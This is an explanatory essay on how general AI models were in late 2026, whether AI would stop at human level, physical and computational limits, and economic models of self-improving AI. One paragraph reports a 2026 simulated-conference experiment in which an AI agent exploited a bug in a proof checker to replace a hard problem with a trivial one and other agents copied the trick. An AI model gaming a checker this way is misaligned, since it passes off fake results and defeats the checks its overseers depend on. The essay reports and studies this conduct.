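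Yudkowsky could reply that the real jump is still to come. In 2021 he called GPT-3 and MuZero weirdly shallow and said that neither was as deeply general as a chimpanzee. He allowed that training methods like theirs might reach breadth before depth, but thought that developers could still find a deeper core of general intelligence. Genewein and colleagues report that AI has recently translated a 500,000-line codebase into another programming language in under two weeks, and found and drafted fixes for nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux operating system. Language models that began as broad and shallow have therefore become much deeper without any visible leap, which makes a hidden core less necessary as an explanation but doesn't rule one out.

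### How general is AI in late 2026?

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI by the abilities of a well-educated adult and proposes a way to measure it. The test covers ten areas, worth 10 points each, based on a well-established psychological theory of human intelligence. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27 out of 100 and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories. Both models are now old, so these scores show the unevenness of AI better than its present level.

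The total depends on the decision to weight every area equally. A system with full marks everywhere except memory would score 90, but it could not learn a new job over several months as a person does.

AI models have soon done well on harder tests too. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of expert-written questions from a wide range of academic subjects, meant to be difficult for the best models. When it came out in early 2025, those models answered fewer than a tenth of the questions correctly, but the leading models now get most of them right. Every question has a definite answer that a computer can mark, so a high score is only weak evidence that a model can manage a project or judge an essay.

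The Epoch Capabilities Index addresses the problem of old tests becoming too easy by combining many benchmarks on one scale. It estimates how difficult each benchmark is from the results of models that have taken several of them, so it can compare models that never took the same test. Genewein and colleagues consider the approach sound for extrapolating progress. But a single number can't show whether a model is equally good at everything, and two models with the same score could have quite different weaknesses.

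Those weaknesses can be hard to guess because AI's abilities are jagged, far above the human level on some tasks and below it on others. An employer can usually assume that a person who writes good legal briefs can also remember yesterday's meeting, but an AI's skill at writing briefs is little evidence that it can remember the meeting. Training explains some of this pattern, because models get the most practice at tasks that people have written about extensively or that computers can check.

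The most important weakness of language models is probably in learning from continuing experience. After release, a model's weights normally stay the same from one conversation to the next. The model can use whatever is in the current text, and developers often let it keep notes and look them up later. Notes work well for facts, such as a client's preferred delivery date, but less well for skills that are hard to put into words, such as a nurse's ability to sense that a patient is getting worse.

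GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 illustrate how much memory matters. The same model's score rose to almost 100% with software that preserved its reasoning between steps, so losing earlier conclusions had caused much of what looked like poor reasoning. Better software may therefore fix some weaknesses without new training. But the test is far shorter than a job, and preserving a few hours of reasoning is easier than building up years of experience.

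### Has AGI arrived?

Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in a 2026 comment in *Nature* that current language models have enough breadth and depth to count as generally intelligent. They reject several common requirements as too strict, including that general intelligence be perfect, cover every possible task or work as a human mind does. No individual person meets the first two, and the third would exclude any intelligent alien. Their evidence includes a 2025 experiment in which people held short text conversations with a human and an AI and tried to tell which was which. Participants picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when it had instructions to play a persona.

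Passing as human for a few minutes is weak evidence of general ability, since the judges may be responding to style. Results in mathematics, science and programming are much better evidence, and those results have become stronger since the comment appeared. The comparison with individual people is also fair. Yudkowsky made a similar point in 2013, noting that many people try and fail to understand linear algebra. He preferred to say that humans have "significantly more generally applicable intelligence" than chimpanzees, which makes generality a matter of degree.

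The doubts of Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus about robustness also apply to these results. A person who passes a medical exam can usually notice when a question makes no sense, but an AI that passes may not. New, private tests can settle some of these doubts, but a test that takes an afternoon can't show whether a system would still be improving at its job after a year.

Much of the disagreement therefore depends on which tasks count. The leading models of late 2026 probably qualify as AGI if the term means matching a typical adult on most cognitive tasks that someone can describe in writing and finish in a day. The evidence that they qualify is much weaker if AGI includes learning an unfamiliar job over months and doing it reliably with little supervision. Chen and colleagues would regard such learning as one ability among many, and would say a system could lack it and still be intelligent,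 as some people with severe amnesia are. That is a reasonable view of intelligence, but the missing ability would still matter to an employer.

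## Is there a reason for AI to stop at human level?

Definitions of AGI use human ability as the benchmark because it is familiar. Progress could still slow down near that level, since language models learn mostly from human writing. But chess programs passed the best human players without slowing down, and people can copy and speed up software in ways that don't work for brains.

### A measure that leaves humans out

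In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Legg and the AI theorist Marcus Hutter define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They turn this into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, which can be a program or a person, and μ is an environment, which can be any game, puzzle or job that a computer could simulate. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, which is at most 1. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The sum runs over all such environments, and each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight.

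There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter give simple ones more weight because reasoning intelligently usually means preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Most people asked what follows 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10. A more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58, but that answer would be wrong on an intelligence test.

Suppose there were only three environments, with complexities of 2, 4 and 10 bits, and the 10-bit one was chess. Their weights would be 1/4, 1/16 and 1/1,024. A chess computer that earned full reward at chess and nothing elsewhere would score about 0.001. A crude learner that earned half the reward in the 2-bit environment, a third in the 4-bit one and nothing at chess would score about 0.146. Legg and Hutter rank Deep Blue below a very basic learning program for the same reason.

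AIXI, a theoretical agent, would get the highest possible score. It considers every computable environment consistent with its experience and chooses the action with the best expected result. Nobody can build AIXI, because no program can calculate K in every case. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) reports that the same problem makes it hard to derive a practical test from the formula.

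The weights are also open to dispute. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports a definition based on decisions across many environments, but rejects using simplicity to justify the weights. The complexities also depend on the programming language, so changing the language could change which of two agents scores higher.

Human intelligence has no special place on this scale. It falls somewhere between random behaviour and AIXI, with room above it. But the formula doesn't show how hard it is to move up the scale. Genewein and colleagues note that brute-force approximations of AIXI need very rapidly growing amounts of computation to improve steadily.

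### How wide is the human range?

Yudkowsky argues that the gap between an ordinary person and Einstein is tiny on a scale that also includes mice and chimpanzees. If so, AI should pass through the human range very quickly. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) compares this argument with the history of AI, which mostly suggests a slower passage.

Much of the evidence comes from Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a group that studies the history of technology. In *The slow traversal of ‘human-level’* (2015), Grace observed that chess programs spent about four decades beating better and better players. AI Impacts later published more careful estimates for chess in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), and for Go, English draughts, StarCraft and image recognition on companion pages.

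| Task | Range crossed | Years taken |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner to better than any human | About 49 (1957–2006) |
| English draughts (checkers) | Beginner to better than any human | 33 to 38 (to 1994) |
| Go | Beginner to better than any human | More than 30 (to 2017) |
| StarCraft | Beginner to high professional | About 21 |
| Recognising objects in ImageNet photographs | Untrained person to trained person | 3 |

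According to Slate Star Codex, Grace explains the slow crossings by mutational load. People share nearly the same brain design, but each person carries a different set of slightly harmful mutations. Similarly, two cars of the same model can perform very differently if one has a faulty engine. A small difference in design can therefore go with a large difference in performance, and an engineer who starts from nothing has to cover that whole range of performance.

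The chess figures also show no sign of a slowdown at human level. The best program's rating rose from about 800 Elo points in 1957 to 2,902 in 2006, when it passed the highest-rated human, and to 3,558 by 2020. That is about 43 points a year up to 2006 and 47 a year afterward. The 1957 rating comes from a graph with no stated source, and ratings of humans and machines aren't perfectly comparable.

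Mathematics has gone much faster. In July 2024, AlphaProof needed days per problem to help earn a silver medal in a contest for school students. In November 2026, Claude and a mathematician at Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis, which the best human mathematicians had failed to prove since 1859. So the width of the human range depends on the task and on how much effort and computing power people put into it. A slow crossing in one field is poor evidence of a slow crossing in another, and no evidence that AI will stop at human level.

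### What copying adds

Training a surgeon takes more than a decade, and training a second one takes just as long. But an operator can duplicate a trained program, with everything it has learned, in the time it takes to copy a file. Genewein and colleagues list other advantages of digital minds. They can read several books in seconds, think faster on faster hardware, hold far more in working memory, and pause or move to another computer. Copies can also pool what they learn, for example by averaging the changes to their weights.

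All of these advantages grow with computing power. But the brain's way of computing may be more energy-efficient. The computer scientist Neil Lawrence also argues that people form compact, powerful concepts because they communicate so slowly, and that machines may not need to develop such concepts.

Copying could make AI very powerful even if no single system ever became cleverer than a person. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year, and that with no growth in spending, better hardware and algorithms alone would cut the cost of a fixed task at least fourfold a year. On these estimates, a company that can afford to run 10,000 human-level AI workers today could run about 100,000 a year from now, or at least 40,000 if its budget stayed the same.

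| Years from now | Workers at tenfold growth | Workers at fourfold growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 | 100,000 | 40,000 |
| 3 | 10 million | 640,000 |
| 5 | 1 billion | 10 million |
| 10 | 100 trillion | 10 billion |

The bottom of the tenfold column isn't realistic. Reaching it would require spending on hardware to grow 2.5-fold every year, or about 9,500-fold in a decade. If spending started at $100 billion a year, it would end at several times the output of the world economy. The fourfold column is more useful, and it still ends with more workers than there are people. At that rate, a task that costs $1 billion in computing today would cost under $1,000 in ten years.

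Both columns are based on the assumption that a worker always needs the same amount of computation. More capable models may need much more, and companies may use new hardware for research or training instead of running more workers. In competitive fields such as cyber-defence, an older and cheaper model may be little use against an attacker with the newest one.

### Do many copies make a superintelligence?

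Genewein and colleagues find it hard to argue that millions or billions of human-level systems, each running far faster than a person, would not be a superintelligence. They then ask which kinds of problems such a group could solve, which is the least certain part of the argument.

What many copies of an AGI could achieve together depends heavily on the level of each copy. If AGI means matching the median adult, a million copies are like a million people who have never studied number theory, and they are unlikely to prove a hard theorem however well they cooperate. To match the tens of thousands of experts in Genewein and colleagues' definition of superintelligence, each copy would have to be at expert level. If they were, the table suggests that there could be enough of them within a year or two.

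Some work can't be split among more workers, but faster thinking can still speed it up. Suppose a project would take one person ten years, and a tenth of it consists of steps that each depend on the one before. With unlimited helpers, the rest takes almost no time, but the project still takes a year. A worker thinking at ten times human speed would finish those steps in about five weeks, as long as none of them involves waiting for something in the physical world.

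Copies also tend to make the same mistakes. If 101 advisers are each right 60% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right about 98% of the time. If all 101 reason identically, the vote is right only 60% of the time. Copies of one model with different instructions fall in between, and Genewein and colleagues consider it an open question how much better such a group does than a single member.

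Fast sharing can spread bad methods too. Genewein and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment by Paglieri and colleagues in which AI agents tried to prove mathematical conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one, and others soon copied the trick. Several agents objected, tried to warn the organisers and finally boycotted the event, but they had no power to stop the cheating.

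Large groups of copies of an expert-level AI would probably be superintelligent at work that can be divided into parts and reliably checked, such as building software or searching for useful molecules. The case is weaker for problems that need one new idea, though a million attempts are more likely to succeed than one if somebody can recognise the idea.

### The abstraction barrier

These copies would all have learned from human writing, which might limit the ideas available to them. Alexander Lerchner of Google DeepMind supplied the philosophical basis for this worry in *The Abstraction Fallacy* (2026), where he argues that nothing in physics is a symbol by itself. A voltage in a chip counts as a 1 only because someone divided the possible voltages into 1s and 0s. In his view, only an agent that has experiences can divide the world into meaningful categories.

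Lerchner's paper is about whether machines can be conscious, but Genewein and colleagues, who include Lerchner, discuss a version of its argument that applies to discovery, which they call the abstraction barrier. AI trained on human concepts might recombine them faster than any person and still be unable to create one as new as "force" once was. They imagine a modern language model trained on as much text as today's models, but with only the science from before Newton. They think it very unlikely that this model could reason its way to general relativity without calculus, universal gravitation or electromagnetism.

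New concepts matter because they make previously impossible thoughts possible, as *Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026) says in discussing Kant. Some evidence suggests that AI has trouble even with familiar concepts. *ConceptARC at Scale* (2026) tested models on 1,600 visual puzzles built around 16 simple ideas, such as inside and outside. Each puzzle has one rule and several test images, and even the best model often got at least one of a puzzle's images wrong. That suggests it had not fully grasped the rule, although using a given concept inconsistently is a different problem from being unable to invent one.

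Even if Lerchner is right that symbols have meaning only for beings with experiences, a machine could still produce a new set of symbols that scientists find useful, so the premise doesn't establish the barrier. MuZero also formed its own categories from raw Atari screens, though Atari games are tiny compared with physics and it learned from the score which categories were useful.

The thought experiment also sets a standard that no individual human would meet. Getting from the science of 1600 to general relativity took three centuries and thousands of people, who built telescopes and clocks and measured things their predecessors could not. The fair comparison is with a large group of AIs that can run experiments over a long period. Genewein and colleagues accept that such a group might pass human level even if each member could not, and that learning by interaction might remove the barrier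 altogether.

Machines would have to test new concepts against the world, as people do. This is a good reason to expect slower progress in sciences that depend on new measurements, but only a weak reason to expect AI to stop at human level.

### Is there only one scale?

Chollet, who argued that benchmarks measure skill rather than general ability, raised a different objection in his 2017 essay *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*. He wrote that intelligence is always adapted to a particular body, environment and culture, so a human brain in an octopus's body would probably not survive for long. He cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that all problem-solving methods do equally well when averaged over every possible problem. He also argued that much of what people can do depends on books, tools and institutions, so a better brain alone might achieve little more.

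Yudkowsky replied that the theorem gives equal weight to worlds in which the past doesn't help predict the future. In the actual world patterns persist, so methods that find them do better than methods that don't. Legg and Hutter make the same assumption in their formula, which gives simple environments more weight. Humans also do well in places very unlike the ones their ancestors evolved in, including orbit. A language model learns from a large share of the books people rely on and can use many of their tools.

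Chollet is right that one number can't describe a mind. Genewein and colleagues agree that two agents with the same score could have very different abilities. But superintelligence doesn't require a single scale. If one system beats another at every task, it ranks higher however the tasks are weighted. An AI that beats people at some tasks but not others isn't yet ahead of them in this sense, and Chollet's objection is strongest while important gaps remain.

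### Arguments that general AI is impossible

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith claim in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022) that AI can't reach human level. They argue that human intelligence comes from the brain and body, which together form a complex system that keeps changing and depends on its surroundings. In their view, no mathematics can model such a system well enough to reproduce its behaviour. They conclude that no computer can have general intelligence, because computers can only run mathematical models.

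The argument also has to assume that a machine must model the brain to do what the brain does. Aeroplanes fly without modelling a bird's muscles. Landgrebe and Smith also said that machines would not master human conversation, but GPT-4.5 has already passed as human in short text chats. Longer relationships between people are a harder test, though ordinary conversation with machines is now routine.

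In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), Iris van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer with a perfect learning method and unlimited examples of human behaviour. The engineer must find a program that responds as a human would, even if it does only slightly better than chance. They prove that this problem is NP-hard. If the standard conjecture about such problems is true, the time any method needs to solve every case grows unmanageably as the situations become more complicated.

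The proof covers every possible pattern of behaviour, including ones with no structure to learn. Michael Guerzhoy pointed out in a 2024 reply that actual human behaviour is a special case and could be far easier to learn. Predicting how a protein folds is also NP-hard in simplified models, yet AlphaFold predicts most protein shapes well. The theorem is also about imitating people, and a machine could be much better at physics than any physicist without behaving like one.

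### The results of autumn 2026

The Riemann hypothesis is that all the zeros of the zeta function, apart from some well-understood exceptions, lie on one particular line. The zeros are the inputs at which the function equals zero, and they control how evenly the prime numbers are spread.

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic announced that a research version of Claude had raised the known minimum share of the Riemann zeta function's nontrivial zeros that lie on the critical line from 41.6% to 67.2%. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard told Scientific American that the problem had needed a "new real idea" and that the result seemed to provide one. Andrew Sutherland of MIT, quoted in Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026), said it showed that AI could do interesting research as well as solve the problems people gave it.

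On October 6, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. Retraction Watch reported that the company withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day over a sign error. One of the results was a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. On November 20, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released the proof he had found with Claude. It is about 17 million lines of Lean, and the Lean community confirmed it within a day.

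Alpöge's account, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, gives some idea of who contributed what. Alpöge was trying to combine two ideas from a simpler problem. He modeled the approach on Stepanov's proof of a related theorem, which relies on functions that equal zero many times over at the same point. Such functions have no obvious equivalent for whole numbers. The simpler problem led Alpöge and Claude to try imitating the effect with a chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one kind of highly symmetric function into another. Claude suggested that the chain would need about √X links to study the primes up to X, or about a thousand for primes up to a million. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that some of Claude's advances went beyond Alpöge's command of the mathematics.

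According to *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), the chain is part of the one really hard step, which limits how far a certain weighted count of primes can rise above its expected value. A zero to the right of the line would push the count past this limit, so no such zero exists. The zeta function is symmetric about the line, so there are no zeros to the left either.

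People have started to shorten and explain the proof. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* reports that Luke Sernau of Anthropic, with colleagues and Claude, cut it to 76,000 lines in five days. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo explained its core in 15 steps. One central idea is to construct objects that must be divisible by very high powers but are too small for that to be easy. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives a much shorter derivation but leaves one necessary bound unproved.

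### Did AI invent new concepts?

Mathematicians haven't settled how much of the full proof is new. Jonathan Keating of Oxford says in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* that the quasi-Riemann proof used many ideas people had already toyed with, while the full proof seemed at first glance to use "completely different ingredients". Maynard thought it too early to say how much was conceptual and how much used existing techniques. Many researchers had expected a proof to require a new theory, and they don't yet know whether this proof contains one.

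Genewein and colleagues place AI's achievements mostly at the first two of the philosopher Margaret Boden's three levels of creativity. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways, exploratory creativity finds new things within an existing framework, and transformative creativity creates a new framework. The Riemann proof is at least a remarkable example of the first two. Theta lifts existed before Claude used them, but Alpöge expected other mathematicians to be astonished by the length Claude suggested for the chain. Most human mathematicians never create a new framework either, so a lack of transformative creativity wouldn't put AI below the human level.

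*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., 2026), a narrower test in physics, gave GPT-6 Astra 50 unpublished research calculations, each of which would typically take a world expert about a day or less. It got 49 right, at an average cost of under $3. Examiners first marked several correct answers wrong because the human solutions had errors. The test shows superhuman speed and perhaps superhuman reliability, but the problems were well defined and stayed within known theories, and people still chose which calculations were worth doing.

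These successes are all in fields where someone can check the answer. This is partly because models get the most useful practice on verifiable tasks, and partly because correct answers are easier to recognize in these fields. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* describes how Lean's small checking program, rewritten in several programming languages to guard against bugs, can confirm a proof that is too long for anyone to read. A brilliant new interpretation of the French Revolution would have no such checker, and historians might argue about it for decades. Mathematics also needs no laboratory experiments, so a fast thinker rarely has to wait.

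Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz also quotes, thinks the same methods should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". The autumn results support this for problems that a computer can test quickly. They are strong evidence against the claim that human-level reasoning is a ceiling in mathematics, but weak evidence about politics, teaching or art.

### The 1911 test

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a direct test of transformative creativity. In 2025 he asked whether an AI with the information available to Einstein in the early 1900s could come up with general relativity, and said the answer was clearly no at the time. In the version The Free Press Journal reported in October 2026, the AI would be trained only on what people knew in 1911, four years before Einstein completed the theory.

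The 1911 date makes the test easier than the thought experiment about the time before Newton. By then Einstein had published special relativity and the idea that gravity and acceleration have the same local effects. Mathematicians had worked out the geometry of curved spaces, and astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit didn't quite fit Newton's theory. Einstein still had to see gravity as the curvature of space and time and then find the right equations, which took several years and help from a mathematician friend, Marcel Grossmann.

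A pass would be strong evidence against the abstraction barrier, provided that no later knowledge had leaked in. This is hard to guarantee because scanned books can have the wrong dates or modern introductions, and researchers who know the answer may give hints without meaning to. A failure would be much weaker evidence for the barrier, because far less text survives from before 1911 than today's models learn from, and the AI might fail because it had too little text to learn from. Even a pass would not show that AI can do the same in biology or economics, where good theories are harder to recognise.

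### Limits on any intelligence

However far AI goes beyond human level, some limits will remain. Genewein and colleagues list several, beginning with physical ones. No signal travels faster than light, and erasing a bit of information at room temperature takes at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. This energy limit still allows far more computation than the human brain appears to perform. The brain runs on about 20 watts, which is in principle enough for about 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second. Estimates of the brain's activity vary widely, but a common one is around 10¹⁵ operations a second. Even if each operation required a thousand erasures, 20 watts could support thousands of times as many operations.

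Computational complexity is a more immediate obstacle. If a problem requires trying every combination of n yes-or-no choices, it takes 2ⁿ steps, and a computer a thousand times as fast can handle only about ten more choices. A superintelligence couldn't play provably perfect chess by searching every game, but it could still play extremely well, as today's programs do, because good approximations need far less computation. Genewein and colleagues stress that it's usually impossible to tell in advance how good an approximation will be, so these limits are little help in predicting whether AI could cure a given disease.

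Logic also limits what any program can do. No program can decide, for every other program, whether it will eventually stop, and no consistent set of rules that a computer can list will prove every truth about whole numbers. These limits don't give people an advantage over machines, and human mathematicians have worked around them for almost a century.

Uncertainty about the world is harder to overcome. If small errors in a weather forecast double every two days, making the measurements a thousand times more precise extends the forecast by only about 20 days. The gain is even smaller in the real atmosphere, because the smallest errors grow fastest.

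The limit most likely to matter soon is the time experiments take. It takes five years to find out whether a new treatment keeps patients alive for five years. AI could design a better trial, run many trials at once, or find an early sign in the blood that predicts who will survive. But checking that the sign is reliable would also take five years, unless older records already contained the answer.

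## When would self-improving AI accelerate, and when would it slow down?

AI that works on improving AI also has to wait for results, because even an excellent new design takes time to train and test. Many people still expect its progress to accelerate, since each version would be better than the last at building its successor. Whether it does depends on how much each improvement helps with the next, how quickly improvements become harder to find, and what the research needs besides thinking.

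### From Good to Chalmers

I. J. Good made the argument in a 1965 paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. It has three steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses every human at all intellectual activities.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than humans can.
3. Each better machine could design a better one in turn, so intelligence would explode.

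The first step in Good's argument is a definition, and the second is hard to dispute. But an intelligence explosion might not follow, although Good thought it "unquestionably" would. Even if every machine could design a better one, the improvements could become smaller or take longer to find.

The philosopher David Chalmers gave a more careful version in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). It distinguishes three levels. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" is as far beyond that human as that human is beyond a mouse. The argument runs:

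1. There will be AI.
2. If there is AI, there will soon be AI+.
3. If there is AI+, there will soon be AI++.
4. So there will be AI++.

Chalmers added that disasters, lack of interest or deliberate prevention could stop the sequence at any point, and allowed decades for "soon".

The argument depends most on the third premise. Chalmers supported it with a proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Under this thesis, a machine that is 10% more capable than its designer can design a successor 10% more capable than itself, and after 50 generations the latest machine is over 100 times as capable as the first designer. If each gain is instead half the previous one (10%, then 5%, then 2.5%), every machine still designs a better one, but capability levels off about 21% above the first designer's.

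In a post, Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) considers it plausible that machine design has diminishing returns like those in chess. If the speed of improvement rose only with the logarithm of intelligence, a machine with an intelligence of 1,000,000 on some scale would improve only three times as fast as one with an intelligence of 100. Intelligence would then grow only slightly faster than linearly.

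### A model of the loop

Economists have a standard way to describe research that gets harder as it advances. Applied to AI, it concerns the software level, S, which measures how much a developer's algorithms can get out of a fixed set of chips. The yearly percentage growth in S is proportional to:

I^λ × S^(−β)

The variable I is research effort. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps. If λ is 1, doubling effort doubles the speed of progress; if λ is 0.5, doubling effort raises the speed by only 41%. The exponent β measures how fast progress gets harder. If β is 1, each doubling of S halves the speed of progress unless effort increases.

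While people do the research, effort grows only as fast as companies can hire. If AI does all of it, better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, so I rises in proportion to S. Replacing I with S in the formula gives S^(λ−β), so growth accelerates only if λ is larger than β, which researchers usually express as a ratio, r = λ/β, above 1.

The table shows three cases in which λ is 1 and the first doubling takes 12 months.

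| β | r | Months for the first three doublings | Time to improve about 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 12, 8.5, 6 | 3.3 years |
| 1 | 1 | 12, 12, 12 | 10 years |
| 2 | 0.5 | 12, 24, 48 | 1,023 years |

Software keeps improving even in the bottom row. It gains the same absolute amount every year, which becomes a smaller and smaller percentage.

In the top row, the doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings would fit into 41 months. Mathematicians call this hyperbolic growth, and Genewein and colleagues trace its application to AI self-improvement back to Ray Solomonoff in 1985. They expect frictions to slow any real growth into an S-shaped curve long before it became infinite, though nobody knows how high the curve would rise before it flattened.

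One such friction is the generation time, which is how long each round of self-improvement takes. By the twentieth doubling in the top row, software would have to double in about 12 hours, far less time than it takes to train a large model. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that growth can't approach infinity at a fixed date unless the generation time quickly approaches zero. Growth can still be faster than exponential without approaching infinity at a fixed date.

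### Are ideas getting harder to find?

In most fields β is clearly above zero. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found falling research productivity everywhere they looked. Their best-known example is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a computer chip. Sustaining that doubling takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

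This finding doesn't settle whether an intelligence explosion will happen, though people often cite it as a reason for doubt. Chip density doubled about 20 times in roughly four decades, while the number of researchers grew 18-fold, or just over four doublings. Density therefore doubled almost five times for each doubling of researchers, which suggests an r of nearly 5. Ideas got harder to find, but much more slowly than chips improved. If better chips had automatically supplied more chip researchers, with factories and laboratories to match, progress would have accelerated.

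The general finding is also disputed. EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* describes a study by Fort and coauthors that followed American firms for more than 40 years. The study found that firms now get, if anything, more ideas per dollar of research, and turn them into growth about as well as before.

### What is r for AI?

Researchers usually estimate r for software the same way they do for chips. If progress stays steady while research effort grows, the extra effort must be just enough to offset the extra difficulty, so r is the growth of software divided by the growth of effort.

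Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho tried several statistical versions of this method in 2024. They estimated r at about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish, but above 1 for some other software, including programs that recognise images. In 2025, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson used such evidence to argue that an explosion driven by software alone was a serious possibility. In a later report, Davidson and Thomas Houlden gave a central estimate of 1.2 for r, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6.

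For language models, the answer depends heavily on how fast algorithms have been improving. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates of this rate and assumes that research effort has roughly tripled each year. The last column of the table follows from these two rates.

| What the estimate covers | Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | r |
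|---|---|---|
| Basic training of small models | 1.5-fold | 0.4 |
| Basic training of the largest models | 2.5-fold | 0.8 |
| Basic training, an earlier estimate | 3-fold | 1.0 |
| All stages of development | 3.5-fold | 1.1 |
| All stages, a 2026 estimate | 10-fold | 2.1 |

Cunningham and colleagues use the middle row, where AI is almost exactly on the boundary between speeding up and slowing down. The effort figure is also uncertain. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing spent on running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. If total effort is now growing much faster than threefold a year and progress hasn't kept up, r is lower than these figures suggest.

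Estimates of r could also be too low, because efficiency measures compare the compute needed to match old results and can miss abilities that no older model had with any amount of compute. But past researchers also had more chips to experiment with every year, so an estimate that credits people with all the progress is too high for a world in which the supply of chips is fixed.

### Thinking and experiments

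*Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* quotes the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel at length. Patel thinks AI research resembles the mathematics at which AI already excels, because in both, results can be checked and persistence helps. AI works at about ten times human speed and doesn't stop at night, so he estimates that one automated researcher would do roughly 50 times as much work in a week as a person.

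But AI researchers spend much of their time waiting for experiments, which run on chips. A company whose researchers suddenly thought 50 times as fast would still have the same number of chips. If it had already been using them all, the researchers would mostly wait in a longer queue to run experiments.

How much self-improving AI accelerates depends partly on whether better thinking can replace experiments. One well-designed experiment may do the job of ten careless ones. But many ideas that work in small models fail in large ones, and it may be impossible to predict which by thinking alone.

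Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 to estimate the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing. This measures how much companies change their mix of the two when the relative price changes by 1%. If it is above 1, the two are substitutes, and extra research work can largely make up for a lack of computing. If it is below 1, they are complements, and a shortage of one limits the value of the other.

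The same data gave opposite answers depending on how the researchers counted computing. When they counted it the usual way, as the number of calculations, the elasticity was 2.58. When they instead counted how many experiments a company could run on models close in size to its best ones, it was −0.10. A negative elasticity makes no sense in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra thinking would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

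A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose the following changes take place at one company over several years.

| Quantity | Change |
|---|---|
| Price of a calculation, relative to a researcher's wage | Falls to a tenth |
| Calculations per researcher | Rise 100-fold |
| Calculations needed for one large experiment | Rise 200-fold |
| Price of a large experiment, relative to a wage | Rises 20-fold |
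| Large experiments per researcher | Fall by half |

In the first two rows, the company responds strongly to cheaper computing. A tenfold price change led to a 100-fold change in the mix, an elasticity of 2. The last two rows describe the same purchases, but there the company seems unable to do without experiments, because a 20-fold price rise only halved their number, an elasticity of about 0.23.

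The first measure is better if small experiments are good guides to large models, and the second is better if new ideas need testing at close to full size. If the elasticity is above 1, the condition for an explosion is still that r exceeds 1. If it is below 1, an explosion requires ideas to get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider that implausible, since a fixed team of human researchers could then cause an explosion without help from AI.

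If the elasticity is exactly 1, fixed computing weakens the loop but doesn't necessarily stop it. Progress then accelerates if r multiplied by the share of research output that comes from thinking exceeds 1. If r is 2 and thinking accounts for 40% of the output, the product is 0.8, so progress slows down.

The evidence for either answer is weak. It consists of only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024, that every company always used a third as much computing for research as for training its models. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate for the same company and year in which experiments took 90% of research and development computing and final training runs only 10%. The assumption weakens the second measure most, because it fixes the number of large experiments in advance.

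AI might also get better at predicting the behaviour of large models from small ones. Each chip would then support more useful experiments, so a limited supply of chips would hold research back less as AI improved. Whitfill and Wu hold this skill constant, so their pessimistic case leaves out one of the most valuable things an AI researcher could learn.

### Other reasons the loop might weaken

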